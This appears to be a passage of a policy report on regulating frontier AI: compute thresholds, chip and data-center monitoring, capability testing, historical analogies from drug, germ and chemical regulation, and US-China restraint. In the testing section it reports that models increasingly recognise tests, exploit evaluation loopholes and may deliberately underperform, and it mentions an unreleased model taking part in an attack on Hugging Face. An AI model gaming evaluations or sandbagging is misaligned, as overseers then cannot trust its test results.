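These inputs are realistic for Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip that researchers still use as a unit of measurement. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for the H800, which has the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks computing power, gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs. At those rates, a run of 10^26 operations takes between 23,000 and 39,000 chips. Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently,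 because most of the work is generating answers to learn from. Denain and Wu assume 1–20% utilisation for it, and at 10% the same number of operations would need about 116,000 chips.

Newer hardware again reduces the number of chips needed. Nvidia's B200 chip reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second, according to Lockwood, who keeps a public reference on such hardware, so about 11,600 would be enough. Nvidia advertises twice that speed, which assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. A regulation would have to specify which figure to use, or a company could miscalculate its total by a factor of two.

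An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 10^26 run therefore draws about 40 megawatts, and the 10^27 run about 400. The 10^26 run costs roughly $100 million to $200 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

That is no longer large for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so 29,000 chips would be under 2% of its fleet. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a single data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 run in a little over three months. A 10^26 run on that many chips would take ten days, so California's quarterly summaries would often come too late to stop it.

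Chinese sites seem to be smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned 1.4 million H100-equivalents, Horinger has about 100,000. It could finish a 10^26 run in a month, but a 10^27 run would take most of a year.

### Who could see it?

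Several firms besides the developer would know something about such a run. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Cloud billing records show how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for oversight today. Software has also distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using signals such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their jobs. Cloud records would miss companies that train in their own data centers, as Google and Meta mostly can.

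A data-center operator could estimate the number of operations in a customer's run. Ahn, Migdal and colleagues (2026), at Nvidia, calculate utilisation from two counters already on the chip, without touching the customer's code. In controlled tests, the corrected estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure. Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation was 0.78. That is probably accurate enough to flag a run near a threshold, but not to settle a dispute over whether the run crossed it.

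Electricity companies would notice a steady 40-megawatt load but couldn't tell what it was for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and that 137 American cryptocurrency mines have a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Satellite images are better for identifying data centers. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. But a satellite image shows only that a data center exists, and a government can usually learn that from building permits in its own country.

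Neither the Chinese filing nor the state laws require cloud firms, data-center operators or utilities to report any of this. Developers name their outside cloud provider on the Chinese form, but the provider files nothing. The 2023 federal executive order, since revoked, covered only clusters above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The owner of a 29,000-H100 cluster would not have had to report it, although the developer would still have had to report the training run.

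### Why a fixed number weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that matched earlier ones using less training compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), averages over many levels of capability with subjective weights, so different weights would give a different figure. MIRI, where Barnett works, favours a halt.

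If the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, a middle value, officials would have to lower a limit of 10^26 to 10^25 within a year to keep blocking the same dangerous ability. A 10^25 run needs 2,900 H100s for 100 days and draws about 4 megawatts, which is below what satellites reliably detect. After another year, the same ability would need 290 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 chips fit in one 12-metre container, so the whole installation would fit in three.

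People who want a halt don't agree on a number either. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which cap training compute. One would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. The last two would also require licensing from 10^25. The caps differ by a factor of 1,000, so a legislature would have no agreed figure to copy.

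A cap on training also misses much of the computation that now makes models better. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer. The state laws count a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to run the model afterward. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found the same omission in the European, British and former federal thresholds. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can try many times.

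Barnett has a partial answer to this. If a model becomes dangerous only when run with a great deal of computing power, only large clusters can run it that way, and officials would already be monitoring those clusters under the regime Barnett proposes. But neither China nor the US states monitor clusters.

Final training runs are also a small part of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu put the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company facing a cap on its largest run could use the chips for efficiency research instead, which would weaken the cap further.

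Some newer proposals therefore limit how a company divides its chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses several from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Another would make companies use models at least nine months old for their AI research. Both come closer to a cap on recursive self-improvement than a training threshold does. They are also harder to check, because an inspector would have to judge whether what a company calls safety research really is safety research.

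Compute thresholds are still useful as a first filter, but someone needs the power to lower them, and regulators need other tests as well. DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, but government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What a capability limit needs

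To forbid the release of any model that could carry out a major cyberattack alone, California would have to choose a test task, such as taking over a simulated company network, and decide how many successes in how many attempts would bar release. Testers would need the model with its safeguards switched off, since a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. They would also need to give it plenty of attempts, along with tools and memory. Ansari argues that an agent's ability depends on this scaffolding as much as on the model, so a test of the bare model could miss it. The state would then have to decide when a changed model needs a new test.

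The official tests in the Chinese filing measure what a chatbot will say. They are the closest either system has to a dangerous-capability test, which measures what an agent can do and requires different staff and equipment.

Test results are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers and officials may miss dangerous capabilities before release. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or do worse than it can, and both mostly make it look safer than it is. If a model breaks into the simulated network, testers know it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, and a capability limit lets models through on the basis of such failures.

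Testers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work, or by watching how a model behaves in daily use inside the company. Both need much more access than an official with a test account has. A legislature could also require the developer to show that a model is safe, so that an inconclusive test would count against release. That would be far stricter than any existing state rule.

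### Who can run the tests?

In both countries, the people who can evaluate frontier models often lack authority over them, and the agencies with authority lack the skill to evaluate them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, a briefing on planned AI safety talks between the two governments, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The briefing infers the gap from the agencies' mandates and recent conduct, without measuring their ability to test models, but its examples are persuasive.

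In the US, the Commerce Department's CAISI has the most experience of testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it can't block a release. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has a narrow remit, but it has tested Anthropic's models for weapons risks in a classified setting since 2024.

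The CAC, by contrast, can keep a service off the market but has no specialised unit for frontier risk. Some of the expertise is in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI in 2025. China's counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing bodies and does no testing itself. Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does.

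No rule connected a test result to the order restricting Anthropic's models or to its end, even though CAISI tested the company's new safeguards in June for the department that had issued the order. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the June 2 executive order doesn't say who may order a company to halt a deployment. The states don't yet have the testers or the power to order a halt, and California's plan to certify private verifiers would supply only the testers.

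### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use new models in-house before releasing them, so the most capable model is usually one the public can't use. An example is the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Waiting for release is also a bad plan because nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted a model's weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that once models can do AI research, officials would have to control how companies run models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive measures.

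China's filing requirement exempts models used only in-house, and California receives summaries of their risks only after the models exist. Europe's AI Act also covers in-house use, with narrow exceptions, though Ansari says its duties at that stage remain undeveloped.

To limit internal use, officials would need notice before a large training run starts and again before staff begin using the resulting model. They would also need evaluators inside the companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested this in September, along with shared checkpoints for testing capabilities. According to *The Law of Stop*, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea the same day. Their support makes a legal duty easier to pass, but it doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or whether they could stop anything.

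### How much of a published halt plan is already there?

Barnett and colleagues sort the tools for a halt into six groups: locating chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring computation, monitoring developers by other means, keeping models from spreading, and restricting research. The Chinese filing and the state laws mostly provide some of the tools for monitoring developers. China has government tests, the states require reports, and California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. The state laws include a compute threshold, which falls under monitoring computation, but they don't cap compute.

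Much of what is missing requires no new technology. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments or restricting what happens in data centers. Monitoring built into chips is much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

Their list is also longer than one country needs to restrain its own companies. Barnett and colleagues want a worldwide halt, so the plans have to account for governments that hide chips from each other. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centers is the part most likely to fail as thresholds fall. A government restraining domestic companies starts with leases, payrolls and tax records. It also has few owners of computing power to monitor, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according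 to Epoch AI.

### Scoring the two systems

The scores below cover the rules in force or enacted by early December 2026. They leave out California's recommendations, the draft Chinese export controls and general emergency powers.

| Requirement | Chinese generative AI filing | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| A legal power to forbid | Partly: officials can withhold clearance for a public service, but can't forbid training or in-house use | No |
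| A rule aimed at the right object | No: it covers services to the Chinese public | Mostly: they cover developers and in-house models, but only above 10^26 operations |
| Information | Partly: detailed, but it arrives after training | Partly: it includes in-house risks, but gives no notice of training runs |
| The ability to check it | Partly: officials test the finished service, mainly for content | Barely: Illinois audits start in 2028, and Cal OES can't inspect |
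| A means of stopping the activity | Partly: officials can suspend a public service | No: fines only |

Chinese regulators can stop AI activity, but their rules cover the wrong things. US state laws cover roughly the right companies but don't give the states the power to stop them. A government that combined China's powers with the states' coverage would still not learn of a training run in time to stop it.

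### What to add first

The times below are estimates based on how long similar steps have taken. Steps that are quick and would be useful under any kind of limit come first.

1. Advance notice of large training runs, and of the first in-house use of the finished model. New York's AI office could arguably require this by regulation in four to eight months, allowing for public comment. The CAC has taken four to twelve months over each new set of rules, and since this one would reach companies with no public product, it would probably need the full year.

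2. Reports from cloud firms and data-center operators about their largest customers. The records exist, so most of the work is legal. A new state or federal law might take six to eighteen months, and drafters could start from the revoked 2023 order. China could probably do it within a year.

3. A power to forbid, held by an official who may also lower the threshold. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect about 13 months from now. China's AI law has no published text. Even if it moved as fast as the Data Security Law, the CAC would then need up to a year for detailed rules, so two to three years seems likely. A State Council regulation could be faster if the leadership wanted it.

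4. A tested way of stopping a run or a model. Officials need to know whom to call at each data center and what that person can switch off. They could prepare this in three to six months while legislators work on the third step. For an online service the action itself is quick, since Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June.

5. Evaluators with access to unreleased models. California plans to use private verifiers, but few people are qualified, so one to three years is realistic. China has capable institutes and would need to give them a mandate and access, which might take one to two years.

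6. Measurements of computation that the developer can't alter. Adapting existing logs and chip counters might take two to three years, the span Ansari gives for tools that exist but need integration. Tamper-resistant meters in the chips themselves would take five and a half to eight.

Much of this work can overlap. The first four steps would give California a crude compute limit in a little over a year and would take China two to three years, though California's limit would have to cover training runs in other states. Efficiency would keep improving in the meantime. At the 10-fold rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train when California's legislators start drafting would take about 10^25 when the law comes into force, so they should choose a limit suited to the later date.

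## Have registration and reporting schemes in other fields grown into limits?

In 1906 Congress required American drug companies to label their products honestly. By the end of 1962 no company could sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. That change took 56 years and two disasters. People who expect AI filing and disclosure rules to grow into limits have this kind of history in mind. Rules on dangerous germs and industrial chemicals took other routes, and one of them failed for decades.

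### Layering and conversion

In political science, Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* uses four categories of rule change, which Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck had set out in 2005. In displacement, lawmakers replace the old rules. In layering, they add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. In conversion, officials put the unchanged text to a new use. In drift, the text stays the same while the world changes, until the rules no longer have the same effect.

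AI regulation already has examples of the last three. California's 2026 proposals would add shutdown orders and outside testing to SB 53. The CAC turned a filing requirement into a licence by withholding filing numbers. The effect of the 10^26-operation threshold is drifting as developers build stronger models with less computation.

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where opponents can block change and the rules leave officials little discretion, and conversion where opponents are weak and officials have plenty of room to interpret. The US fits the first description well because AI companies can lobby and sue, and SB 53 spells out its duties and numerical threshold. In China, the CAC faces much less resistance and works from vague phrases such as "social mobilization", which fits the second.

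Conversion does happen in the United States, though. Mahoney and Thelen cite the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress deliberately made weak in 1964. Its staff worked with civil rights groups to bring lawsuits, and the courts' broad reading of the law made it one of the strongest anti-discrimination regimes in the world. SB 53 leaves less room for this because only the Attorney General can sue for its penalties.

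### Medicines

The 1906 act let officials seize impure or mislabelled drugs. It did not forbid harmful ones, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the 1938 act. A company could sell a lethal medicine as long as the label was accurate. Even false labels were hard to fight. Officials spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims removed from a single remedy.

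Officials who set out to fix the law in 1933 soon found that amendments would not be enough and wrote a new act, but they kept the old policing framework. Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system and doubted that the science was ready for one. Even the milder bill spent five years in Congress, where industry groups got provisions removed. One of these would have let the government add substances to a list of habit-forming drugs that needed warnings. California's legislature made a similar cut to SB 53 when it removed the Attorney General's power to update a definition.

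In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug. Its staff had checked the product for appearance, flavour and fragrance. The solvent was a poison related to antifreeze, and it killed over 100 people, many of them children, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history. Inspectors tracked down almost all of the 240 gallons on the market. Their only legal ground was that the product was mislabelled, because an "elixir" has to contain alcohol and this one had none.

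The act President Roosevelt signed in June 1938 required companies to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it after 60 days unless officials objected or asked for more time. Under the 1906 act, an agency had already gained inspectors, chemists and long experience of the law's defects, but the check before sale was new. Cavers thought the poisoning might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills.

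The next step took another 24 years. By the early 1960s Senator Estes Kefauver was holding hearings on drug prices, with little success. Meanwhile Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, was reviewing thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness. Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and refused to clear the drug, despite pressure from the company. Doctors then linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in Europe, according to Clarke's *50 Years*, written for the FDA.

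So the notice procedure could already keep a drug off the market if the official running it was stubborn enough. But companies could still hand out uncleared drugs for "experimental" use. According to *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990), about 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide that way, 624 of them reported as pregnant. Nobody knew the exact number because the companies and doctors kept poor records.

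Both houses of Congress unanimously passed Kefauver's bill, which became the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962). The amendments required companies to get the FDA's positive approval before selling a drug, and to prove that it was effective as well as safe. They also let the government demand animal-test results before a company tried a drug on people, and suspend an approval immediately if there was an imminent hazard.

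The 1962 Drug Amendments also created a register of drug manufacturers. Congress registered the industry and imposed controls on it in the same law, 24 years after it had introduced checks on new drugs, whereas in the usual argument for latent capacity a government registers an industry first and controls it later.

The FDA then had to review thousands of drugs that it had cleared for safety alone since 1938. Control of drugs already on sale stayed weak for decades. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) shows that each scare led Congress to strengthen the check before sale. When doctors were prescribing tranquillisers, sedatives and stimulants to about a fifth of American adults a year, officials repeatedly tried to restrict these drugs and mostly failed. Companies and doctors had come to rely on a bargain in which approval was hard to get but officials rarely interfered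 afterwards. China's AI filing could develop in the same way, with ever stricter tests before launch and little control over anything else.

### Dangerous germs

In 1996 Congress told the government to control shipments of the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the rule, which took effect on April 15, 1997, according to the Federal Register (2002). According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, a laboratory had to register to send or receive any of 42 agents, and had to show that it had proper safety measures and a legitimate research need.

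Before 2001, a U.S. laboratory that kept anthrax but never shipped it did not have to register. In opening remarks at a House of Representatives hearing during that period, a speaker warned of "inadequate controls on who can possess these deadly agents". The gap remained until someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001, killing five people.

Within weeks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act of October 26, 2001, which restricted who could possess the agents and set criminal penalties, according to the CDC's *FAQ for Select Agent Regulation (42 CFR 73)*. A fuller law in June 2002 covered possession and use as well as transfers, and the CDC rule implementing it required registration, security plans, staff training and inspections. The Attorney General had to assess the security risk of everyone who needed access.

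The government reused the 1997 scheme's list of agents, office and registration procedure. But officials did not know who held the agents, so they had to order every facility in the country to report its holdings by the autumn of 2002. According to Brickley's *Bioagent control faulted*, that autumn, weeks before the new rule, GAO reported "significant management weaknesses" in how the CDC registered laboratories, and the gaps were large enough that terrorists might have obtained the agents.

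This is probably the closest precedent for AI. China's filing rules don't cover a model used only inside a company, just as the earlier American rules didn't cover anthrax kept in a freezer. American officials needed a new law to regulate that anthrax.

The germ rules did become a kind of limit. The current regulations forbid certain experiments without prior approval, including some that would make a listed germ resistant to medicines. By 2017 or 2018 the programme covered 276 laboratories and almost 4,000 people, according to a later U.S. House of Representatives hearing. A regulator can keep track of that many laboratories, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers.

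The type of disaster also affected what the rules cover. According to GAO, Britain and Canada regulate all potentially hazardous germs and concentrate on safety because laboratory accidents prompted their rules. The American programme, which followed terrorist attacks, covers a list of agents that might be used as weapons. If a cyberattack prompts the first real limit on frontier AI, legislators may well focus it on hacking and leave other dangers for later.

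### Industrial chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was stronger on paper than the early drug and germ rules. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and the EPA could restrict or ban any chemical that posed an unreasonable risk. California, New York and Illinois have given their AI agencies no comparable power to impose restrictions or bans.

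But companies didn't have to test a chemical before notifying the EPA, and the agency estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, and it often needed the tests to show that. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is similarly circular. The EPA also added about 62,000 chemicals already in use to an official inventory without reviewing them.

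The EPA's power to ban chemicals proved hard to use. The agency began work on asbestos in 1979 and banned almost all products containing it in 1989. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people, and they found that the agency had not properly considered milder ones. For the next 25 years the EPA did not use that power to ban another chemical. The one ban that Congress had written into the act itself, on a group of chemicals called PCBs, stayed in force.

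Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, 40 years after passing it. States had started to restrict chemicals on their own, and manufacturers preferred a single federal system. No single disaster prompted the change. The EPA kept its inventory, notices and staff, but the legal test changed. Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording and told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. The EPA also had to reach a decision on each new chemical before production could start, so the chemical rules moved from notice to approval, as the drug rules had in 1962. In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still used in the country, 35 years after its first attempt.

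California's legislators could repeat the 1976 mistake by letting officials shut down an AI model only when no milder measure would work. The EPA failed to prove this for asbestos after ten years of work, and a California official might have only days to prove it to a judge about a system that few people understand.

### Video games in China

China turned an approval system for mobile games into a cap on their number without a new law. Since July 2016 every mobile game has needed government approval before release, mainly so that officials can check its content. In August 2018 the Ministry of Education and seven other bodies published a plan to reduce short-sightedness among children, with one line instructing the press and publication regulator to control the total number of online games and limit new ones.

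Officials had already stopped issuing approvals that March, during a government reorganisation, and did not resume until December. They stopped again for about eight months from July 2021. Industry counts put approvals at more than 9,000 in 2017, roughly 1,500 in 2019 and about 500 in 2022. Part of the fall was due to stricter content rules rather than the cap.

This is good evidence for Hogue-Spears's view that Beijing could turn its AI filing into a limit on release by changing what officials ask for. Officials used an approval system they already ran to pursue a new goal, protecting children's eyesight. But studios needed approval only to publish a game, so the cap did not limit development, and neither does the AI filing.

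### How much did the earlier schemes speed things up?

| Change | Years since the previous step | What forced it | From the event to the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938: notice before sale | 32 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths | 8 months |
| Drugs, 1962: approval before sale | 24 | Thalidomide | Under 3 months from the first American press reports |
| Germs, 2002: control of possession | 5 | Anthrax letters | 8 months |
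| Chemicals, 2016: workable power to ban | 40 | State laws, and a change of mind in the industry | No single event |
| Chinese games, 2018: cap on numbers | 2 | A campaign on children's eyesight | No new law |

The American drug and germ rules stayed the same for years and then changed within months of a disaster. The schemes did little to bring about these changes. The House had heard about the gap in the germ rules before 2001, and Kefauver's campaign was stalling until the thalidomide disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes the idea that new regulation follows tragedies as "commonplace" among scholars. These cases fit that idea, as does California's turn towards limits after the incidents of 2026.

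An existing scheme may still shorten the time it takes to pass limits after a disaster. Britain had no official safety check on new drugs when thalidomide's effects became known in late 1961. A voluntary committee began reviewing them in 1964, and compulsory licensing started only in 1971. The United States, which already had a notice procedure to amend, passed its approval law in less than a year. This comparison is about the best available evidence that a weak scheme saves time, but it covers only two countries with different politics, and Britain's voluntary committee made a law there less urgent. Congress also already had bills before it in 1937 and 1962, which may have mattered as much as the agencies did.

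Even the quick cases are slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a limit that comes five years after the reporting rule will apply to a very different technology. The quick changes also came after people had died. In 1937 inspectors could collect the poison from shops, but nobody could collect an open-weight model that way.

### Schemes that never grew

Historians write about registries that became limits, so anyone who looks for examples will find some. Nachlis warns that scholars of American government mostly look for cases in which the state grew stronger and pass over its weaknesses. These examples can therefore show that a registry can become a limit and what that took, but not how likely it is.

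Some schemes have not grown into limits. Since 1994, companies have had to notify the FDA 75 days before selling a dietary supplement with a new ingredient. The rule resembles the FDA's 1938 procedure for drugs, but after 32 years it still requires only a notice. The FDA banned ephedra, a stimulant linked to deaths, in 2004, but Congress has not required approval for supplements in general. A 1986 law, passed after the Bhopal gas leak in India, requires large factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Other laws limit some of those releases, but the reporting scheme itself has never set a cap on them.

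A scheme can also shrink. The FDA used a power from the 1938 act to decide which drugs were too dangerous to sell without a prescription. In 1951, when Congress wrote the prescription requirement into law, opponents of regulation attached an amendment that took this decision away from the agency, according to Nachlis. In AI, the federal duty to report large training runs ended after fifteen months.

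## Would ready-made machinery make restraint between the United States and China more likely?

Congress could tighten its rules on drugs and germs without considering what other countries would do, but a government that limits frontier AI has to think about its rivals. The faster both sides can go from deciding on a limit to enforcing it, the less risky it is to go first.

### Two weeks or two years

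Suppose the United States stops its largest training runs after China promises to do the same. China needs two weeks to enforce its limit, and the US needs another four weeks to verify it. If China keeps its word, the US has lost two weeks of its lead. If China doesn't, the US finds out after six weeks and lets its companies resume.

If China needs two years, the US loses that time even if China is completely honest. If the computation needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year, a Chinese company would need a hundredth as much after two years, compared with about three-quarters as much after six weeks.

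Whether Washington should take the risk depends on how much it wants a joint pause. Let V be the number of weeks of lead it would give up to get one, p the chance that China follows, L the weeks China needs to impose its limit and C the weeks the US needs to check. Going first breaks even when

p × (V − L) = (1 − p) × (L + C)

At even odds, the numbers come out like this:

| China's time to impose a limit | US time to check | Lead lost if China follows | Lead lost if it doesn't | Break-even value of a joint pause |
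|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 26 weeks | 2 weeks | 28 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 104 weeks | 4 weeks | 104 weeks | 108 weeks | 212 weeks |

A government that only moderately wanted a pause might accept the risk in the top row. To accept the risk in the bottom row, it would have to value a joint pause more than a four-year lead.

The bottom row makes slow countries look a bit worse than they should, because Washington wouldn't wait two years to find out that China was cheating. If Beijing had published no draft law after six months, the US could give up. Even then, the break-even value would still be 130 weeks, since most of the loss comes from waiting for an honest partner. The middle row is the more serious problem for the argument, because a quick limit is much less useful if the other side needs half a year to confirm it, and the Chinese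 filings are mostly secret.

In this example, China's ability to act quickly protects the United States, and the reverse would be true if Beijing went first. So a government that builds quick machinery at home gains mainly because its rival becomes more willing to go first.

Speed also makes a conditional promise ("we will stop if you stop") easier to believe. The other side can test a promise to act within two weeks almost at once, while a promise to act within two years may have to survive an election. Congress could shorten the American delay by passing the limit in advance and making it take effect when the president certifies that China has one. A precedent is an 1890 tariff law that told the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries that taxed American exports unfairly. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Field v. Clark* (1892).

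Neither country is near the two-week case for a limit on training. California would need a little over a year for a crude compute limit and China two to three years, if the estimates above are roughly right. In June, Washington restricted Anthropic's models within days, but that order didn't stop anyone from training.

### What else governments might do with quick tools

Ready-made machinery also gives each side a reason to wait. A worried government has to start now if a limit takes two years to put in place, but if it takes two weeks, the government loses little by waiting for better evidence or for the other side to go first. Both governments could have the machinery ready and not use it until something went badly wrong.

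A government might even cite its existing powers instead of adopting a limit. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that in September Trump named the Justice Department as the main guardrail on advanced AI and said he would leave regulation unchanged. If this account, from a minor news site, is accurate, Trump was treating the department's ability to prosecute people afterwards as a reason not to set rules beforehand.

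Officials who can impose a limit quickly may also be able to lift it quickly, as Lutnick did after 18 days. This makes it safer for a country to pause first, because it can resume. It also makes the pause less reassuring to the rival, which has to keep checking that it is still in force.

If either government blocked a model's public release but kept using the model itself, its rival would not see that as restraint. The US framework for testing models with strong hacking abilities gives the National Security Agency a central role, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that this agency has an offensive as well as a defensive cyber mission. Its director also commands the military's cyber forces. An official in Beijing could reasonably see the 30 days of early access as a month in which American hackers have the best model to themselves. China's military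 has its own teams that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

Officials can also use these tools to help favoured firms. Lutnick's list of approved users and China's local subsidies for filed models both show how a safety procedure can decide which firms do well. A rival government might then see a new safety limit as industrial policy and feel no need to match it.

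Some people doubt that speed matters much because they think the obstacle is intent. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should pair narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. On that view p, the chance that China follows, is close to zero, and no machinery makes it worth going first. If p is one in ten, even the two-week limit has a break-even value of 56 weeks.

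ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, as saying that the US can hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". If Washington will cooperate only while it is ahead, any pause that narrows its lead also weakens its reason to cooperate.

### What the two governments said

The talks restarted at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a Concordia AI brief published in AI Safety in China, describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. Bessent wanted a "protocol" of best practices to keep AI models away from nonstate actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Both governments can share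 that goal without limiting themselves.

Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The presidents disagreed in public. Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep it "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). But both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American tech sector to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

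*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' official sentences on the outcome, which are almost the same. Both announce a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither text mentions domestic rules.

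In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both governments test models before release, so the exchange would at least draw on existing practice. They might not have much to share, though. The CAC mostly tests for forbidden content, which is of little use to Washington, and the American test of hacking ability is classified, partly because the threshold could reveal something about US cyber operations.

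The Shenzhen summit on November 19 added a pledge on military AI. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but no official statement seems to confirm it. On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

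It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place separately or became part of the summit. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

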